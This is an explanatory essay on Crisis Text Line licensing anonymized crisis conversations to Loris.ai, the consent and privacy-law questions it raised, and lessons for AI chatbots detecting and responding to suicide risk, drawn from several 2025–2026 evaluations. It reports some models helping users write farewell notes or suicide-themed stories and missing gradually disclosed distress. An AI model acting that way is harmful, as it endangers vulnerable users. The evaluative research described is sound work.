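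In March 2018, two months after the license, Loris advertised customer-service software. By August 2021 it was promoting a tool that detects a customer's mood in a chat and helps the customer-service agent write a reply, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

In June 2020, Crisis Text Line's employees raised serious concerns about how the organization was run, including its data practices. Its leadership changed, and boyd became chair and chose to deal with staff problems before data practices. The board froze the agreement with Loris but did not end it. The service says Loris last accessed data at the beginning of 2020.

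Politico published its investigation on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line first defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, stressing that it had shared only scrubbed data and that Loris was the only for-profit company to receive any. On January 31, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), demanded that both organizations end the arrangement. Crisis Text Line announced that evening that it had done so, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

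Shout uses Crisis Text Line's software and had shared anonymized data with Crisis Text Line. Both organizations told the BBC that Loris never received UK conversations.

### What became of the data and the models

In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line announced on January 31 that it had asked Loris to delete the data. Three years later, the service's chief executive, Trujillo, wrote that it had "required the return or deletion" of the data. Neither statement confirms that Loris complied. The request also raises a question about the original safeguards, because Loris should have had little or nothing to delete if it had worked only inside an environment that the service controlled.

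It isn't clear how many conversations Loris used. In August 2021 it promoted its AI as the product of "analysing nearly 200 million messages" and traced its origins to Crisis Text Line. But Crisis Text Line's 2020 report covered only 129 million messages, and Loris had no access after the start of that year. Loris may have quoted the service's latest total or included messages from other sources.

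Deleting transcripts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. To remove it, Loris would have had to discard the models and train new ones on other data. The company told Politico that its AI had "evolved" to include e-commerce and other business data, which could mean that the new data supplemented the crisis conversations or replaced them. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reported in February 2022 that there had been no comment on whether Loris would keep selling products it had already built with texters' data.

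Contentsquare, a digital analytics company, agreed to buy Loris in July 2025 and completed the purchase on October 23 (Contentsquare, 2025). It advertises Loris's "proprietary AI models" as proven on more than half a billion interactions. Loris has had years of business data, so those models may now draw little on crisis conversations. Contentsquare doesn't mention Crisis Text Line in its announcement or explain how Loris trained the models. It did not announce a price, but Loris had raised $19 million from investors, according to CDP Institute's *Contentsquare Buys Conversation Analytics Vendor Loris AI*.

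In March 2022, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Crisis Text Line's consent practices. Reierson attributes this request to the FCC as a whole, but the letter he cites came from Carr alone. Neither Reierson's commentary, published in December 2024, nor Eysenbach's editorial on the case mentions a resulting investigation. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have conducted one and taken no action.

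### The case for the arrangement

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that Loris was never supposed to know who the texters were. The service removed identifying details before sharing conversations with Loris, and set its software to remove too much rather than too little. Reierson, the arrangement's most persistent critic, does not claim that Loris identified anyone.

The relationship was also public. Loris advertised its connection with Crisis Text Line, so anyone who followed the company could have learned where its software came from. Every texter received a link to terms that allowed data sharing.

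Boyd's account of the charity's finances is the most persuasive part of the defense. A free service needs income every year, and funders kept urging the charity to find other sources. Large technology companies sent it people in crisis but paid little or nothing towards the cost. The board had turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright, and it had misgivings about billing insurers, who also mostly wanted the data. With a stake in a successful company, the charity could have paid for counseling without selling the data outright or billing insurers.

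Another reason Boyd voted for Loris was that fewer people might need a crisis line if more people learned to calm someone in distress. Crisis Text Line hoped its techniques would reduce stress for customers and the employees who deal with them.

The last two arguments looked better in 2018 than they do now. Trujillo writes that Crisis Text Line "did not receive financial gain" from the relationship, so the charity risked its reputation and got no money for it. Trujillo wrote this in January 2025, nine months before Contentsquare completed its purchase. Trujillo also writes that the service cut all ties with Loris in 2022. This suggests that it no longer held shares, but Trujillo doesn't explain what happened to them.

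Teaching people to calm others didn't require the transcripts either. The board had discussed running paid courses itself, and experienced counselors could have taught those courses with invented examples. Boyd says that, in hindsight, the vote should have gone the other way.

### The case against it

Crisis Text Line collected the conversations to help people in crisis and later allowed a company to use them for another purpose. Some texters had written while the service was still promising on its website not to use the data commercially. Few of them are likely to have seen this promise, since it was on a page for researchers. The terms they accepted also gave the service broad rights over the data. But researchers and their universities' review boards had reason to rely on the promise. Eysenbach suggests that reversing it was the service's "cardinal mistake", because people who accept research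 on their data may still object to commercial use. He cites evidence that the public trusts companies with health data less than researchers.

Santa Clara University's *Crisis Data*, an ethics case study, describes critics who argued that even anonymized data should not be used for purposes texters wouldn't have expected. A texter might reasonably expect a service to learn from old conversations how to help the next person, but helping a company deal with an angry customer is much further from the reason they texted.

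The consent problem is worse for commercial use than for research. Stanford's Jennifer King told Politico that the service might have legal consent but questioned whether it had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". Research projects went before a review board, but no comparable outside body had to approve the license to Loris.

Wired's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* proposes a test: would texters have continued if the service had told them in its first automatic message that it would use their conversation to help its for-profit subsidiary build customer-support tools? If many would have left, the service depended on their not knowing, but if most would have stayed, it had little to lose by telling them.

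Reierson accuses Lublin of self-dealing because she headed both organizations and so was in effect making a deal with herself. Boyd partly answers this by reporting that the board debated and approved the plan, but a vote doesn't show that the charity got a fair price. An outsider would need to know what Loris paid for the license, how large a stake Lublin held, and whether anyone independent had valued the data. Neither boyd nor Reierson gives these details. Trujillo, who took over later, discloses having worked for Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris, but never held shares in the company.

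Megan Ranney, one of the outside experts on the service's data ethics committee, said the service had not told them about its role in creating Loris. This undermines the claim that the relationship was open. Reierson also points out that the 2019 paper on the research program describes a decision not to set up a separate company for sharing research data, but does not mention that one already existed for commercial use.

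The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also objected to how Crisis Text Line used its name. In its first defense, Crisis Text Line wrote that independent watchdogs had "substantiated" its scrubbing process, and quoted EPIC calling the service "a model steward of personal data". The phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting the service's request for access to phone locations in emergencies. EPIC (2022) replied that it had based the letter on a conversation about academic research, had never reviewed the technology, and had not discussed Loris. It called the quotation "out of context" and "wrong".

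EPIC went further than objecting to poor consent, arguing that no scrubbing technique or wording in the terms could make commercial use of such conversations acceptable. This position would rule out commercial use even if every texter had agreed in advance and the profits paid for more counselors. Someone who believes adults may give their data to whomever they like could accept the complaint about consent and still reject EPIC's conclusion.

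Carr warned that the damage could spread to other helplines, including the national Lifeline, according to The Hedgehog Review (2022). This is plausible, since someone who hears that "a suicide hotline" shared its data may not remember which one, but nobody cited here measured the effect. Crisis Text Line's record number of US contacts in 2025 suggests that trust did not collapse. But contacts also rise with need and publicity, and we can't tell from them how many people stayed away or wrote less openly. A survey could ask people with recent suicidal thoughts whether worries about data had stopped them from texting.

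### What the 2026 privacy policy allows

Crisis Text Line's privacy policy, updated on April 17, 2026, allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason" and keep that data indefinitely. It keeps identifying data for up to seven years, then deletes it or removes the identifying details.

Researchers get data through a formal process with contracts, but that process doesn't limit other kinds of sharing. The policy doesn't ban commercial use, so a new license like the one with Loris would be consistent with it if the data counted as non-identifiable.

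Texters who send DELETE must confirm the request, and the service may refuse it if, for example, erasing the data would take unreasonable technical effort, conflict with a police matter or harm the service's own interests. The service also can't take back non-identifiable data that it has already shared, so sending the request early gives a texter a better chance of keeping a conversation from being shared.

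The service's public assurances are much warmer than its 2026 policy. The table compares the policy with several assurances from Trujillo's letter and from Crisis Text Line's *Your Digital Rights* page, dated September 2023.

| Public assurance | Under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Texters "shouldn't have to worry about your data's privacy, security, and use" (*Your Digital Rights*) | The service may share non-identifiable data for any reason |
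| The service has never "monetized personally identifiable information" (Trujillo) | Nothing rules out earning money from de-identified conversations |
| Texters can ask for deletion "simply by texting or messaging the word DELETE" (Trujillo) | The service may refuse, and can't recall data it has shared |
| The service does "what's right—not just what's required" (*Your Digital Rights*) | It claims an exemption from the federal law on children's online privacy |

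None of these assurances is plainly false. The second is carefully limited to identifying data, while the Loris dispute was about anonymized data. The first is harder to defend, because texters have reason to worry about how their data will be used when a service reserves the right to share it for any reason.

Under its *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy*, Crisis Text Line also records volunteers' side of each conversation, their posts in its community forum, and their survey answers.

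A narrower policy would be easy to write. It could list the permitted purposes, require the ethics committee to approve any other, and apply to each conversation the rules in force when the texter wrote. Reierson suggests a code of ethics that prohibits commercial use. Any such rule would be weak because the service could remove it, as it could the 2016 promise. A contract with a funder or an independent trustee would be harder to change.

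### Trackers on helpline websites

A helpline that shares no conversations can still reveal who has sought help. The Markup's *Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity* (2023) found that dozens of websites tied to the 988 line were sending visitors' data to Facebook through the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that website owners install to measure and target their advertising. When someone opens a page, the code makes their browser send Meta a record of which page it was, and it can also report what they tap.

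The Markup tested the websites of 186 local centers, according to Techdirt's *More Suicide Resource Orgs Found To Be Monetizing Sensitive User Data*. The data often showed that the visitor had tapped a button to call for help, according to beSpacific's *Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity*, a summary of the investigation. The findings date from 2023, and centers may have removed the code since.

Website tracker data contains far less than a transcript but can be easier to connect to a person. A scrubbed transcript no longer includes the person's name or phone number, whereas a tracker can send Meta an IP address or an identifier that matches a Facebook account. If someone shares a computer with an abusive partner, an advertisement for counseling could reveal to the partner that they sought help.

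The Guardian's *Mental health websites sent vulnerable users’ sensitive data to Facebook* describes the same problem at British charities, one of which said it had immediately paused its use of the Pixel. Meta replied that its policies forbid organizations from sending sensitive information through its tools and that its system is designed to filter out what it can detect. That leaves much of the responsibility with small charities that may have installed the Pixel just to find donors.

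According to Crisis Text Line's 2026 policy, its website uses cookies, pixels and tools from several outside companies, including Google Analytics. These tools may receive a visitor's IP address and information about "whether you have reached out to us before". The service may use this kind of data to recruit volunteers and donors. The policy doesn't specify whether these trackers run on the page where people open a web chat. Someone who texts the number without visiting the website avoids them.

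A helpline could keep advertising code on its donation pages and remove it from every page where people look for help. It would then know less about which advertisements bring in texters, though it could still count texts and chats on its own systems.

### Which laws apply

US privacy law leaves large gaps in protection for people who text a free, nonprofit helpline. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, covers insurers and health providers that send information electronically for purposes such as insurance claims. It usually doesn't cover a text line that bills nobody. Crisis Text Line would probably have come under HIPAA if its board had chosen to bill insurers. Some 988 centers belong to clinics that bill insurers, so two people who text the same number may have different legal protection.

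| Law | Free nonprofit helpline | Company that receives its data |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Usually not covered | Usually not covered, unless it works for a covered provider |
| FTC Act (unfair or deceptive practices) | Generally not covered | Covered |
| COPPA (websites' data on children under 13) | Generally not covered | Covered if it runs a service for children or knowingly collects their data |
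| California's consumer privacy law | Generally not covered | Covered above certain sizes |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Covered | Covered |
| UK data protection law | Covered if it serves people in the UK | Covered if it operates there |

The limits of the FTC Act would have complicated the inquiry Carr wanted, because the FTC could more easily have investigated Loris than the charity whose consent practices he complained about. State attorneys general have more power over charities, including over deals that unfairly benefit the people who run them.

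Crisis Text Line says it is exempt from COPPA because of its tax status as a charity. The exemption depends on whether the FTC Act covers the organization, but a genuine charity is normally exempt under that test too. So a 12-year-old who writes to a crisis line may have less protection under this law than one who signs up for a commercial game.

Washington's law, in force since 2024, closes part of the gap. An organization must get consent to collect or share health data beyond what it needs to provide the service someone asked for, and a separate signed authorization to sell it. Accepting general terms of use, which is how Crisis Text Line's users agree to its policy, doesn't count as consent under the law.

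But this law, like most of the others, doesn't apply to data that an organization has properly de-identified. A service that removes names and forbids anyone to restore them can argue that the transcripts are no longer personal data. If a regulator found that the stories left in the transcripts could still identify people, Crisis Text Line would need consent in Washington for much of the sharing it permits itself "for any reason."

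## Applying the lessons to AI chatbots

Many people now tell a chatbot what they might once have texted to a crisis line. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which 37% had used a chatbot at least occasionally for their mental health or wellbeing. Two-thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude rather than a mental health app. The paper also reports that 20% of these users thought a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide.

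### What differs from a crisis line

A chatbot answers within seconds no matter how many people are writing, so when its software detects danger, it changes its reply rather than reordering a queue. A false alarm can delay other people only if it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, who has a queue.

Most people who use chatbots are not seeking crisis support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At Crisis Text Line, suicide comes up in more than a quarter of conversations. But for every 100 million people who use a chatbot in a week, 0.15% is 150,000 people, about 20 times the number of Crisis Text Line conversations that mention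 suicide in a week. OpenAI says its figures are initial estimates that may change as its methods improve.

A crisis conversation is usually over within an hour, but someone may write to a chatbot every day for months, sometimes in separate chats that the chatbot treats as unrelated. Crisis line volunteers also have a supervisor to turn to, whereas often no human is watching a chatbot's conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

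### Detecting risk in ordinary conversation

False alarms are an even bigger problem for chatbots than for crisis lines. If a classifier had the same error rates as the 2021 counseling-service model by Xu and colleagues, and 0.05% of messages were worrying, only about 1 flag in 130 would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

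How many false alarms a chatbot can tolerate depends on what a flag does. If a flag only makes the chatbot ask how the user is coping, a false alarm does little harm. Human review takes far more staff time. If each review took ten minutes, reading the conversations of those 150,000 people would take about 625 full-time staff, even with no false alarms. A developer therefore needs a low threshold for changing the chatbot's reply and a much higher one for sending a conversation to human review.

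Recent models are fairly good at recognizing danger that someone describes openly. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals had labeled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including active and passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, and for whether each crisis was past or ongoing. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 each matched the professionals' labels exactly on 82% of posts, compared with 50% for a small Llama model. Combining three leading models by majority vote raised the figure to 84.5%.

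Those figures are probably somewhat inflated, because an expert rechecked the human labels only where they differed from the GPT and Claude outputs, which would tend to raise those models' scores. About 69% of the posts described a crisis, so the test also can't show how many false alarms a model would raise in everyday chats about topics such as recipes and homework.

Crisis lines learned to identify urgent texters from their opening messages, but this mostly does not work for chatbots. People who text a crisis line usually want to talk about what is wrong, whereas a student asking a chatbot for help with coursework may mention poor sleep, then a lost appetite, then missed classes, each in passing and many messages apart.

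Peart and colleagues tested this with three community mental health support workers. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, all built on the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. Each scenario had five cues that were worrying together, though none was a crisis on its own. The user either mentioned all five in the last message or spread them across the conversation. The support workers decided in advance what a good response would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task altogether. The table shows how often models met that standard in more than 7,400 conversations.

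| Models | All cues in one message | Cues spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The user's messages were scripted, so the two versions differed only in where the cues appeared. That difference made good responses rare for four of the six models. The standard for a good response came from only three people, and other practitioners might have set a different one. But the results for the two Claude models show that the gap is not inherent to the technology.

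Other tests in 2026 found similar weaknesses. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations with adolescents. Telling the chatbots to consider teenagers' needs cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians for the company Mpathic, six models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when risk was subtle or developed slowly. A separate classifier that monitors the conversation can help, but the one in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) still detected risk later than human annotators.

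OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which are kept for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if a serious concern arises.

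OpenAI reports that its May 2026 updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The updates concern acute danger, so they may do little for users like those in Peart and colleagues' scenarios, who are struggling but haven't mentioned suicide.

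### Asking about suicide

Asking directly about suicide makes sense for a chatbot, as it does for a counselor, but only when the user's messages contain signs of risk. A crisis line can ask in every conversation because nearly everyone who writes to it is distressed. If a chatbot also asked people who only wanted a recipe, users would soon learn to ignore the question. A chatbot therefore has to detect signs of risk well to know when to ask.

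Current models are better at judging what is appropriate than at finding out more about a person's risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated patients, with up to 20 turns per conversation. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, though some patients were not at risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, the configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

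Instructions to act more like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models, and giving models more time to reason did not improve their performance on average. A score near 100 on judgement may also mean that the test has become too easy. The automated grader was consistent with the clinicians' agreed ratings, but the clinicians gave the same rating of suicide severity only 65.7% of the time. The simulated patients resembled real users, but this comparison covered only conversations without risk, so it provides little evidence of how realistic the dangerous conversations were.

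The follow-up questions about a plan, the means and a timeframe also need to change. A counselor asks them partly to decide whether to call a supervisor. A chatbot usually has no supervisor, but it can use the answers to help the user put the means out of reach, suggest a person who could stay the night, or urge the user to call emergency services now.

People may be more honest with a machine. Peart and colleagues describe a study of interviews with a virtual human, in which participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose personal information than those who thought they were talking to a person. That advantage could disappear if users learned that an honest answer might bring the police. Some texters are already careful about what they tell crisis lines because they fear this.

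### Responding once the danger is clear

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published by TIME in October, Nix (2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. This description fits a benchmark that the AI company Scale AI published the same month. The benchmark's details make the failure look less stark than the headline does.

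*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. They also set the criteria for a good reply in each conversation, by heavily revising a language model's draft. Three other language models judged whether each reply met them. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria when they prepared those replies.

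| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still included some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they fully recognized. More often, they gave general advice where the clinicians wanted something specific, or mentioned a service early on but left it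 out of the final reply.

"Good at spotting distress" also slightly overstates the models' performance. Judging from the figures, they met all the recognition criteria in only about two-thirds of the conversations. Some of those failures are debatable, because the clinicians disagreed most about this part of the test. They had never settled whether a reply must name the distress or can show understanding in other ways.

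Crisis-line findings on wording are the easiest for a chatbot to adopt. Fuller messages from counselors were associated with better ratings, and chatbots readily write long, warm replies. But models that were compassionate most of the time still failed to de-escalate more than half the time, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain their failures. Longer replies also tended to score higher in *DistressBench*. Adjusting for length would drop the best model from first place to seventh, though this adjustment may be too harsh because a reply needs some length to include a safety plan.

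Replies scored about the same when disclosures were more urgent, averaging 70.0% when users were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they had begun to act. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations because of its safety filter, and a user would have no way to know that was the reason. The filter blocked about a third of conversations with rising agitation but fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

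Chatbots also get requests that crisis counselors never do. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an evaluation of 77 model variants based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts, including some from Crisis Text Line, helped choose the behaviors to measure. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and connected users with human support more often than older ones. But some newer models still helped with farewell notes, or with stories that were probably about the user's own suicide.

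A request for help writing a note to a relative can look ordinary unless the rest of the conversation shows that the user is at risk. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may tell the user to seek support and supply the requested text in the same reply. That reply would pass a test that only checks for a hotline number. With chatbots, the request itself may be the warning sign, a lesson that crisis lines never had to learn.

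### Referral, review and the law

The crisis-line model fits chatbots worst when a user needs to be handed over to other services. A volunteer's supervisor can send emergency services, but ChatGPT refers the user to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It did review threats to harm other people and could report those.

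OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) adds something between a hotline number and a police visit. Adults can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious self-harm concern, the process has three steps:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
2. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
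3. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript.

Teenagers' accounts have a separate system that alerts parents. Trusted Contact addresses several objections to emergency dispatch, because the user agrees beforehand, chooses who will be told, and is warned before any notification goes out. But it protects only people who have someone to name and set it up while they were well. An hour is also a long time if the user has already harmed themselves. OpenAI hasn't reported how many users have chosen a contact or how often notifications were mistaken.

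Anthropic relies partly on similar detection. It told Axios that it combines expert-informed training with classifiers that look for signs of crisis and show support in real time.

State laws require much less. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. Since January 2026, California has required a protocol that includes referrals. Peart and colleagues object that both laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and leave out distress that builds gradually, which most models miss.

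Referral alone no longer separates good chatbots from bad ones. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) held 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply 99.7% of the time. That result is far better than the *DistressBench* figures suggest, mainly because the disclosures were explicit and any recommendation counted.

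### Stay in the conversation or hand over?

The simulated user in Nepal and colleagues' study then refused the recommendation to seek outside help, and refused again each time the chatbot repeated it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, so it almost always stopped after the first. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five model lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

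The Claude models gave up on the referral but still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely stopped recommending help, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. For example, Claude Opus 5 answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

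In 2025, the concern was that chatbots would withdraw from conversations about suicide. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. Each message added one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants' judgments of 829 replies showed that the model became less likely to invite further conversation as the risk factors accumulated.

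That study tested one fairly small model with five orderings of the risk factors, so it couldn't show how common the problem was. The problem seems less common now. In Nepal and colleagues' conversations, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of replies after a refusal. A different fault may have replaced it, though the two studies used different models and scripts.

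The main argument for staying in the conversation comes from Judd and colleagues, who say that a chatbot that pulls back when someone mentions suicide can seem to be dismissing or abandoning them, which may stop them from seeking help elsewhere. Texters have made similar complaints about counselors who sent them lists of resources too early. Many users also have nowhere else to turn for help that night, or have tried a hotline and don't want to again.

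The argument for handing over to a person starts with the fact that a chatbot can't sit with someone or send anyone to look for them if they stop replying. It may also take the place of people who could. In a three-week experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, people who used a deliberately flattering chatbot became nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Crisis counselors work towards a plan and an end to the conversation, whereas users can return to a chatbot the next evening.

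A referral helps only if someone answers. If 0.15% of 10 million American users showed signs of suicidal intent each week and one in five of them texted 988, the line would receive about 13,000 more texts a month, an 11% increase over September 2025. Developers that send people to crisis lines therefore have a reason to help pay for them.

Crisis counselors stay in the conversation while they help the texter reach a roommate, a parent or a doctor. A chatbot could do the same by asking why the user is reluctant to contact anyone and helping them address that reason. A user who fears the police needs a different answer from one who thinks their problem is too small. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2% asked about such obstacles.

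Nobody knows yet how persistent a chatbot should be, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could learn more by randomly varying the chatbot's reply to a user's first refusal, using only versions that clinicians consider safe, and asking willing users the next day whether they had talked to anyone. The number of referrals and the time users spent in the conversation would be poor measures of success.

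### Who may use the conversations

The lessons about consent apply even more strongly to chatbots. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms to get help with an essay has even less reason than a texter to expect that those terms will later cover a disclosure about suicide. A user's chat history may also reveal far more than a crisis transcript, because it can hold months of conversations about work, health and family.

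Companies can sometimes support research without sharing transcripts. For Transluce's evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats themselves and passed on anonymized patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Sharing only these patterns protects users better than sharing conversations with identifying details removed, but it lets the companies decide what outsiders learn about their products.

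If a chatbot company is sold or goes bankrupt, its users' conversations may pass to a new owner. That could expose people more than the licensing of crisis conversations to Loris.ai did, because Loris received transcripts without names, while a buyer that kept the chatbot running would presumably get chats still linked to people's accounts. A company's promise never to sell conversations may not hold in a bankruptcy, where other people help decide what happens to them. Deleting old conversations on a fixed schedule would be safer than relying on such a promise, because deleted conversations can't be sold.

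Crisis services can also share what they have learned without sharing the conversations themselves. On August 17, 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) joined the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, as a founding standards partner. It will help write standards for how AI products should handle self-harm, suicidality and emotional manipulation when they talk with young people. The institute expects to publish the first standards in late 2026 or early 2027.

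Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* explains that young people's distress can be indirect and build up across a conversation, so products must do more than recognize a few dangerous words. If the standards follow that reasoning, they will have to test products in long conversations and after a user refuses a referral, which current laws don't require. Neither organization has said whether the institute will see texters' conversations or only what Crisis Text Line has learned from them, and after the Loris case, texters have good reason to want a written answer.
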